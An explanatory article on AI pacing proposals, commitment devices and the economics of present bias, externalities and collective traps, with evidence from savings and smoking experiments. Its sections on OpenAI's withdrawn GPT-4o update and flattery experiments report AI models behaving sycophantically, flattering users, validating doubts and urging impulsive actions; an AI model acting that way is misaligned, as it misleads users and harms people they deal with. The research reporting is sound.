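# Can binding rules override short-run demand for AI deployment in favour of long-run safety?

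## What it means to bind AI deployment

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also asked Congress to require the whole industry to wait. Anthropic set its own delay and can end it, and customers and competitors are pressing it to do so. This raises the question of whether any rule could hold a company, an industry or a whole public to a slower pace, and who would have the right to impose one.

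Participants in this debate use the term "pacing". A post introducing work by the Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, defines it as deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities, which could allow time for other precautions such as better security around biology laboratories.

### Deployment and the demand for it

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. The familiar kind is public release, when a company opens a model to subscribers or to other businesses. Companies also deploy models internally, for instance to write software or run experiments, and they can do so before any customer has access. A rule that covers only public release therefore doesn't restrict internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has lately paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the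 full internal deployment of one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. This is a limit on development, but it also limits deployment indirectly, because nobody can deploy a model that does not exist yet.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are both examples. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, so any law that singles out frontier developers needs a test for who they are. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier developers and exempt smaller companies.

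Internal deployment has become contentious mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Each model would design and train the next, which would be better at the job. Amodei thinks models cannot yet do this but could in the near future. For now, human researchers use AI as a tool, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. This concern has led to interest in a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a model may not be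 used for a stated purpose. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

Short-run demand is what users, customers and firms choose or ask for now, as shown in their use, purchases and lobbying. It can serve serious purposes, as when a hospital wants a better diagnostic model this month or a research team inside a frontier developer wants the newest model for its experiments. Long-run preference is what a person or group would choose for a later date, before the immediate reward is at hand. Someone might hold in January that companies should test every model for months before release, then in June subscribe to a barely tested one on the day it comes out. One possible reason for the switch is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Competition gives firms another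 reason, and Amodei (2026) warned in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom spurred on by commercial incentives.

A person who expects AI to speed up medicine could want fast deployment when judging from a distance as well as on impulse. In the September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease just a few years before a cure arrived. Setting short-run demand against long-run safety assumes that people judging from a distance would choose safety, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

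### Predictions, promises and rules

A company that talks about holding a model back may be doing one of three things. It may be predicting its own conduct, given what it now knows and wants. If it later acts otherwise, the prediction was wrong, but others have little cause for complaint. It may be making a promise, which gives others reason to rely on its word and to fairly reproach it for going back on it. Or it may be describing a rule that a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract can enforce by making the company comply or pay.

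A binding rule here means one that those it restricts cannot drop at will, because breaking or lifting it would bring a significant loss or require someone else's consent. The arrangement that makes a rule binding is called a commitment device. It can be a deposit that is forfeited if the rule is broken, a contract, a statute or an independent agency.

Much of what frontier developers have announced falls short of this. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Whether this is a promise or a prediction, it depends on what the company believes, and the company itself judges whether it holds that belief. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice that he had been wrong and then stop. The 14-day wait is firmer, since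 anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited that long. Still, Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and the company could also cut it short. He writes that Anthropic hopes to formalize such steps over time, which implies that it has not yet done so.

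The line between a promise and a binding rule is not sharp, because the definition depends on what a company loses by breaking its commitment, and breaking a promise can also do a company serious harm. Amodei claims that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that abandoned a well-known safeguard would presumably lose recruits, and that risk might lead it to keep its promise even if no court would enforce it. But he is an interested party, and the loss would have to outweigh what the company could gain at that moment by going ahead. His own essay suggests that this gain could be large, since he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can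 easily follow a rule while nobody wants to break it, so compliance during such a period is weak evidence that the rule binds.

### Who binds whom

Self-binding means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song draws sailors on to the rocks, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to plug their own ears with wax. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short post on an internet forum, asks what could restrain humanity in the same way, so that people might enjoy the breakthroughs of AI and survive them. Ulysses chose the ropes for himself, but the crew wore the wax on his orders. Proposals to bind AI deployment also combine self-imposed limits with limits imposed on others, in proportions that depend on who sets the limit and for whom.

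| Relation | Who sets the limit | Whose choices it restricts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer binds itself | The developer | Its own | The developer, unless it has given someone else a say |
| Rivals bind one another | The companies or states that reach an agreement | Those of each party, in return for the others' restraint | The parties together, or one that walks away and bears the cost |
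| A state binds firms and users | A legislature, or an agency acting under its laws | Those of everyone the law covers | The legislature or the agency, sometimes a court |

Only the developer that limits itself is clearly binding itself. Even here, the "self" is a company whose managers, staff and investors may want different things. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its owners now include people who had no part in its earlier commitments. Customers go without a model they would have liked, but they can usually switch to a competitor.

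When rivals bind one another, each accepts a limit on condition that the others do too. A company that waits alone loses ground, but it need not lose any if everyone waits. The difficulty is knowing whether the others are waiting. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company argued that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there were a credible way to show that they had slowed. The same article cites the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call to slow down was genuine. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, also proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Such agreements have the consent of the companies they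 bind, but not of those companies' customers.

When a state binds firms and users, the public may be binding itself, or some people may be binding others. If most citizens use AI products and want the newest ones, but elect representatives who pass a law delaying them, the public has bound itself. If the people who voted for the delay hardly use AI, and those who depend on it voted against, some people are restricting others, even if the law is worded identically. Actual laws lie somewhere in between, depending on how far the people who choose the rule overlap with those who give something up under it. Polls are a rough guide to this overlap at best. In a September 2026 survey, 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but an opinion about speed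 is not consent to a particular limit, and the figure does not show how many of the 64% would have to give anything up.

The reasons supporters can give for a law depend on whether it binds them or restricts other people. People have a reason to bind themselves if they will be glad of the limit later. Restricting others requires a different kind of reason, very often an externality, which is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Amodei's case for compulsion is of this second kind. According to Diario TI, he holds that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be as compulsory as it is in aviation and medicines. This kind of argument does not depend on anyone's weakness of will, so it would apply even if every company and every user had thought the matter through and still preferred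 to go fast.

### Two meanings of "can"

Whether a binding rule can override short-run demand depends partly on whether it is effective, meaning that it changes what companies and users do when they would rather do otherwise, and survives their efforts to weaken, repeal or evade it. Zvi supports compulsory risk reports for frontier developers but worries that a company could game them, which would make the requirement ineffective. Rules can also be repealed. In the Ulysses post, the captain, once untied, might order the ship to turn back or hire a new crew who know nothing of the rocks. Similarly, a new legislature can usually undo the work of the last one. A rule must also arrive before the deployment it is meant to prevent. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI can be transformed in the several years that Congress may take to act. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the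 advocacy group Irreplaceable, goes further and wants to halt all frontier development so that Congress has time to write good legislation, the Associated Press reports.

Binding AI deployment also raises a question of legitimacy, meaning whether those who impose a rule have the right to do so. A rule can be effective without being legitimate, or the reverse. A handful of companies could privately agree to withhold some medical use of AI from everyone, and keep to the agreement perfectly, without having any right to decide the matter for patients. An elected legislature could ban the same use after full debate but fail to fund any inspectors to enforce the ban.

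According to Fortune, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI, in a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025. Amodei had said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper's question of legitimacy applies to releasing a powerful model as much as to withholding one, because either way a company decides for people who have no say. Anyone who objects to unelected executives slowing AI down would also need to justify letting those executives accelerate it.

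Being elected gives a legislature a better claim than a company to restrict AI deployment, but that claim has limits. A majority can make a minority bear the burden of its caution, and Amodei himself acknowledges that governments have grave powers they should usually be slow to use. The claim is also weaker when the restricted companies have shaped the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft that would have limited the government's ability to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, feared that Amodei's own proposal could lead to regulatory capture, where the overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, and that companies would continue to act dangerously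 with official approval. Such a law would do little to restrain companies and would give them authority they had not earned.

### The main positions

Supporters of legal restrictions want limits that companies cannot waive, but they differ on how strict those limits should be. Amodei asks for compulsory waiting but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities) and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. That regulation is the pause's exit condition, the stated event or finding that allows someone to lift a restriction.

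Others would have leading companies or states agree to slow down together, provided each can check on the rest. A more permissive approach is to leave the matter to the companies. President Donald Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and in September 2026 he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors, as the Associated Press reports.

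Opponents of restriction want AI development to keep accelerating. Trump and several of his allies agree, and he regards the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market. OpenAI favours some limits but argues that competition drives progress, gives people options and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is strongest against rules that only the largest developers could afford to follow.

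## Why people and firms may want deployment that works against their long-run interests

People's free choice of AI products is some evidence that the products benefit them, as opponents of restriction can reasonably argue, but economists have studied several situations in which this inference fails. Four may apply to AI: people may overvalue immediate rewards, the harm may fall on someone else, each user may use a product only because others do, or users may not know about the harm. A rule that addresses one of these causes may not address another.

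### Present bias

Economists usually represent present bias with the quasi-hyperbolic model of discounting. A person who is deciding now values a course of action at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...)

Here u₀ is the benefit or harm the person feels now, u₁ is the benefit or harm one period later, and u₂ is the benefit or harm two periods later. The factor δ (delta) stands for ordinary patience and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The factor β (beta) reduces the weight of all future effects equally, whether they come next week or next year. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

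Suppose that releasing a model brings a user a gain of 10 that day and a harm of 14 one period later. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that present bias is the only kind of discounting. One period before release, the gain and the harm both lie in the future, so β applies to both. The user values release at 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and rejects it. On release day, β applies only to the harm, so release is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 and the user wants it, even though the model is the same and the user has learned nothing new. This reversal is an example of time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best when the user made it is no longer the one they prefer when the time comes to carry it out.

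Impatience alone does not produce a reversal. Someone with no present bias who heavily discounts the future (δ = 0.6) also values release at 1.6 on release day. A period earlier, the value is 0.6 × 1.6, or 0.96, so this person wants the release at both times and has no use for a rule against it. Reversal also depends on the size of the harm. In the original example, the user reverses only if the harm is between 10 and about 16.7. If the harm is smaller, the user approves of the release even in advance, and if it is larger, the user refuses even on the day.

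Users who foresee their own reversal have a reason to ask for a rule in advance, and the rule need not be severe. On the day, they value release at 1.6, so an immediate penalty of 2 would be enough to deter them. If the penalty came one period later, they would discount it as well, and it would have to exceed about 2.7. A delay between the decision and the release would also work, because it puts the gain back into the future, and the user again values release at −2.4. But a user who waits first and decides afterwards will face the same temptation at the end of the wait. That kind of waiting period may be useful for testing a model, but it does little for self-control.

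A company could put short-run gains ahead of its long-run interests if the managers who make its decisions have present bias, or if their bonuses depend on quarterly growth.

### Harm that falls on others

If a firm instead receives the gain of 10 and people outside the firm suffer the harm of 14, the harm is an externality. The firm counts only the gain, so it values release at 10 on the day and, with the same β, at 6 one period earlier. Its preferences are consistent, and it never wants a rule to bind it, although release causes a net loss of 4 across everyone affected.

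The rule therefore has to come from someone else. A legislature could forbid the release, make the firm liable for the damage, or charge it a sum equal to the harm (a Pigouvian tax). If the firm had to pay 14 on release, it would be 4 worse off and would hold the model back. Unlike a ban, a tax would still let a firm that stood to gain 20 pay and go ahead, and the total effect would be positive. But a firm with present bias would have to pay at once, because a bill due a period later would count for only 8.4 and the firm would release the model anyway. Taxes and liability also work only if someone can estimate the harm and the firm can pay for it, and neither is likely in a catastrophe.

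Deployment can also benefit outsiders. If an AI system speeds up work on a vaccine, it protects people who never paid for the system, and a firm that counts only its own revenue may deploy it too late or too narrowly. Externalities are therefore a reason to correct a firm's decision whether it deploys too much or too little.

### Collective traps

People may also use a product they would rather did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. If the product is free, a person is in a trap when they are better off using it than going without it while others use it, but would be better off still if nobody used it.

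The researchers tested this on TikTok and Instagram with American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Participants first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that a computer would generate an offer, and that a student picked for the study would get it only if their answers showed they would accept that amount. Participants then answered the same question, but supposing that all the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they considered deactivating all these students' accounts, including their own, and said whether they would pay for this or would need to be paid to agree to it.

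| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if the other students had offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit if others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. In the researchers' framework, the $79 gap measures how bad it is to be the one person without TikTok. For Instagram the gap is $53. People who did not use the platforms suffered too. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something for their peers to leave it. Among users who wished that the platform did not exist, the most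 common reason for staying was the fear of missing out, given by 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. In a comparison group asked about map apps, which have no social side, only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts about the study probably did not create the result. The final version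 appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a trap can catch even fully rational people with perfect self-control. Trapped users want a rule only if it also covers other people, so a tool that lets each of them block the app individually is of little use. The 2026 brief favours limits on features that make life worse for non-users, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account. It also suggests that groups of friends or students voluntarily agree to take breaks from the platforms, although some of its authors have an interest in this remedy because they founded Nomo, a company that organizes such breaks. Its authors doubt that a broad ban for adults would make sense, because many users benefit from the platforms.

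The dollar figures don't carry over to AI, but the structure may. A job applicant might prefer that nobody used AI to write applications, yet use it anyway because being the only one who doesn't would be a disadvantage. Frontier developers racing one another could be in a similar position. The 2024 paper also mentions survey evidence, which it calls suggestive, that many consumers would like companies to release new versions of products less often. This is close to the case of AI models, but the question was hypothetical and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers.

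### Harm that users cannot see

In the fourth case the user bears the harm and has no present bias, but expects the harm to be 5 when it will be 14. Release therefore looks like a gain of 5, but a user who knew the true figure would expect a loss of 4 and decline. Better information may then achieve the same result as a ban. A law could require developers to test their models for the harm and publish the results in a form that users understand. People for whom the harm is small could still use the models.

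Disclosure does little for the other three causes. The user with present bias already knew about the 14, the trapped student already dislikes TikTok, and a firm may already know what its product does to strangers. People also can't disclose a harm that nobody has found yet, so in that case a delay for testing comes before any label.

We can tell the causes apart by watching what people do. If people are present-biased, they should choose differently in advance than on the day. If they lack information, they should change their minds when they learn about the harm. If they are in a trap, they should be willing to give up the product provided others do too. Evidence of an externality has to come from people who don't use the product.

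### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A clear example of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

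User feedback influenced this update twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch. Late in training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that score highly. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

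In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This is thin evidence of present bias. A thumbs-up rates one response, usually on the spot, and OpenAI does not report that the users who liked the update had asked beforehand for a franker model or later regretted their ratings. They may have been unable to recognize the flattery, because a user who reads that a business plan is brilliant cannot see that the model is telling thousands of other people the same thing.

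OpenAI's own conduct is a little closer to the textbook pattern. Its written policy, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk for some time, but it launched the update anyway when the ratings were good. Ignorance explains this almost as well, because the staff who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style and had not identified the problem as sycophancy. However, this account comes from OpenAI, and a company would probably rather admit to a gap in its tests than to being swayed by good ratings.

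OpenAI's remedies cover both explanations. The company said that it would add tests for sycophancy, which addresses the lack of information. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. This is the kind of rule needed to counter present bias, because OpenAI made it before the moment when it expects to be tempted, although it can still drop the commitment.

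### The protests over GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI later faced the opposite problem when it withdrew a model that some users badly wanted to keep. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, and announced in early 2026 that API access to it would end in February. Protesters organized under the hashtag #keep4o.

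Their reasons were mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of the 1,482 posts it analysed. Other users had long built their work around the model and complained that OpenAI had removed it without warning. Many objected to losing the choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts, nearly 10% of which concerned user rights and the governance of AI. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English after the August switch, including one from a user who described crying all morning and another from a user who complained mainly about GPT-5's reasoning.

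These protests are poor evidence of present bias, and in one respect they are evidence against it. People with present bias want something when they can have it immediately, but when they think ahead, they wish they would use it less. The protesters wanted future access and were still asking for it months after the first switch. A person who campaigns to have a model available next year is expressing a long-run preference, even if others think it unwise.

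The protests cannot show what GPT-4o users in general wanted, because people who were glad to be rid of the model had little reason to post. The model may also have partly shaped the long-run preference. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so much that they oppose its retirement. If that is right, asking these users to judge from a distance would not help, because their attachment would have shaped that judgement too.

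### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can separate the appeal of flattery from everything else people like about a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

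The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

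In both experiments, participants who got the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The sycophantic version also made them more convinced that they had been in the right (by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones) and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%).

The comparison was between flattery and disapproval, with no neutral version, so these results show that people prefer support to blame. They may not prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Each participant also saw only one version and rated it straight afterwards. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills these gaps with an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one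 they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The study gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided alone, after talking to the ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had made more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot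 tended to move people away from their initial leanings, probably because it also gave them information they had overlooked.

The two sets of findings are compatible if people enjoy some agreement but dislike it when a chatbot agrees too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. The kind of question probably matters too, since someone who has fallen out with a friend is likely to want support more than someone choosing between investments is.

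Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it attracts users. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time when they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. OpenAI's withdrawal of its overly flattering update also suggests that too much flattery can hurt a company, at least when people notice it.

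### Whether users knew what they wanted

A critic of restriction could argue that most of this evidence shows people who knew what they wanted and got it. When 500 participants could choose between three AI systems, those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have wanted a sympathetic listener and recognized one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to use AI for it. People tended to want it for the tasks where they later found it useful and enjoyable, although only minutes passed between the two answers.

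This reading is weak because many users misjudged what they were getting. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to the sycophantic model called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who talked to the critical model said the same of theirs. Unlike someone who wants comfort and gets it, someone who wants an impartial opinion and gets flattery is mistaken about the product, which is a problem of information.

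Labelling responses as AI-written may not make their flattery less influential. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people to the version of their study published in *Science*, in which they attributed the same responses to either an AI or a human. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. The label disclosed only who wrote the response. A warning that the writer was likely to take the reader's side might work better.

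The AI's flattery in these experiments also had an externality, because it affected the other person in the dispute, who had no say in which AI the participant consulted. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received the critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

Present bias has the weakest support of the causes that bear on flattery. To detect it, researchers would need to ask people on Monday which model they want for a difficult conversation on Friday, then let them change their minds on Friday. If many people chose the frank model on Monday and switched to the flattering one on Friday, they would show the reversal in the worked example. If some also paid on Monday to make their choice final, they would be asking for a binding rule. Cheng and colleagues questioned each participant only once,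 so their results cannot show whether anyone would have chosen differently in advance. A legislature that wanted to limit flattery now could justify doing so better by citing users' mistaken belief that the advice is impartial, and the harm to the people users quarrel with, than by claiming that users lack self-control.

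## How commitment devices work, and how they have performed for individuals

Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have studied how people can bind their own later choices. More recently, experimenters have offered commitment devices to several thousand savers, smokers and gym members.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that people who draw up the best plan for their future spending generally won't want to follow it later, unless they discount the future at a constant rate. People who foresee this can precommit by removing the options they expect to regret or making them more expensive. If they can't precommit, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. For example, someone who knows they will waste any money left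 in December might plan to spend it on a new roof in October.

Thomas Schelling, an economist best known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, wrote a series of essays on the subject from the late 1970s. He called it self-command and described two selves who take turns being in charge, each trying to outwit the other. He collected everyday tactics, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed, and some drastic ones. For example, a clinic in Denver let patients with a cocaine addiction write a letter confessing to their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address his to the board that licensed him. The clinic tested patients at random and sent the letter if a test showed cocaine.

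Schelling also explained why the law gives little help to people who want to bind themselves. A contract binds because the other party can insist on it. When people promise something only to themselves, the only person who could insist is the one who wants to be let off. The Denver patients avoided this problem by bringing in the clinic, but a company that makes a promise only to itself still has it.

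The philosopher Jon Elster gave a stricter definition in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves when they act now to make it more likely that they will carry out a particular decision later, and the act must start some process in the outside world. A firm resolution does not count, because it exists only in the mind of the person who may abandon it. Binding must also be easier at the time than resisting would be later, or people would not bind themselves. Elster regarded Ulysses as neither fully rational nor irrational. A fully rational man would have sailed past the Sirens unaided, but Ulysses knew his weakness and planned for it by having himself tied to the mast. Elster later doubted that constitutions bind a society in the same way.

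### The steps of a commitment device

Circe warns Ulysses about the sirens, so he foresees the temptation. He decides to be tied up before the ship comes within earshot, while he can still think clearly. He hands control to sailors who will not hear the song, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. When the ship reaches the sirens he does beg, and the crew ignore him. They untie him once the danger is past.

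A plan can fail at any of these points. People see no need for a restraint if they do not expect temptation, or no longer want one if they wait until they are tempted. If they can release themselves, they probably will. If nobody has arranged for their release, a restraint meant for one afternoon may last much longer than they intended.

### How large a penalty must be

Many devices leave the tempting option open but attach a penalty to it. In the earlier example, where release brings a gain of 10 and a later harm of 14, a user with a β of 0.6 expects to be 1.6 better off by breaking a plan not to release. An immediate penalty of 2 would deter this user. If the penalty were only 1, the user would still expect to be 0.6 better off, and so would break the plan and incur the penalty.

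A penalty too small to deter release leaves the user worse off than no penalty. If we count both periods equally, a user who releases loses 4 without a penalty and 5 with a penalty of 1.

In general, to keep a user to the plan, an immediate penalty has to be larger than g − βh, where g is the gain from breaking the plan and h is the harm that follows. With the same gain and harm, a user with a β of 0.7 needs a penalty above 0.2, and a user with a β of 0.5 needs one above 3. A user who is slightly wrong about their own β can therefore be very wrong about the penalty they need. Users who believe their β is 0.7 might think a penalty of 0.5 is more than enough, but they will break the plan if their β is really 0.6.

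The economist Anett John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, builds this mistake into a model of saving. A person earns 1 in each of two periods and wants to buy something that costs p, which is more than 1 but no more than 2. Having it is worth b to them, which is more than p. To afford it they must save p − 1 in the first period, but in each period there is a probability λ (lambda) that illness or some other shock wipes out their income. The smallest penalty that will make them save is

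D = (p − 1) − β[λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)(b − 1)]

The first part is what they give up now by saving. The part in square brackets is what they can expect in return, either their savings back if a shock prevents the purchase or the extra value of the purchase if it does not. Suppose that p is 1.5, b is 1.6 and shocks never happen. A person with a β of 0.5 needs a penalty of 0.2. If they think their β is 0.7, they will choose a penalty of 0.08 and then fail to save.

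People using a commitment device might choose an enormous penalty to make sure it works, but a shock could then force them to pay it through no fault of their own. In John's model, people who know themselves perfectly choose the smallest penalty that works. People who realize they need help but overestimate their self-control, even slightly, choose a penalty that is too small, and they would have been better off without the offer. People who know they have a severe present bias may refuse to sign up, because the penalty they need is too large to risk. Low demand for a commitment device therefore does not prove that few people have a problem with self-control.

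### Devices for savers and smokers

Three field experiments in the southern Philippines tested different kinds of restraint. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 existing or former clients of a rural bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or total they had chosen. Clients could withdraw early if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member, or official proof that they were moving away. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the main difference was the lock. Clients could also buy a money box that only the bank could unlock, and 167 of the 202 who opened an account bought one.

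Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, had the same bank offer smokers a deposit contract. Smokers paid in at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add more each week for six months, but could not withdraw anything. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money to those who passed and gave the rest to charity. By the end of the contract the average client had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

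John's own experiment, with another bank, included 913 people who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. Bank staff helped them draw up a savings plan and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. John then offered half of them a contract to pay in a fixed amount every week or two. Clients who fell three instalments behind lost a penalty they had set themselves, which also went to charity. John offered a separate quarter of the sample an account with a lock on withdrawals, copied from the earlier experiment.

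| Experiment | Restraint | Share of those offered who took it | Average effect of the offer | Share of takers who fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Lock on withdrawals | 28% | 411 pesos more in savings after a year | 50% paid in nothing after the opening deposit |
| Giné and colleagues | Deposit at risk | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more people passing a nicotine test after a year | 66% failed the six-month test |
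| John | Penalty for missed instalments | 27% | 429 pesos more in savings by the goal date | 55% defaulted |

The average effects cover everyone who received an offer, including the majority who turned it down, and are large for such cheap interventions. The 411 pesos are an increase of about 80% on clients' previous savings, and the smoking contract raised the number of people who quit by more than a third.

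Both results are less certain than they look. The 411-peso effect is significant only at the 10% level. In the study by Ashraf and colleagues, bank staff also visited a separate group of clients and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. The locked account's advantage over this encouragement was 288 pesos, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A few wealthy savers can distort these averages, but they cannot distort the share of clients who saved more, and the locked account does better on that measure. Clients offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to increase their savings at all, and about 6 points more likely than clients who received only encouragement. The lock probably helped, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

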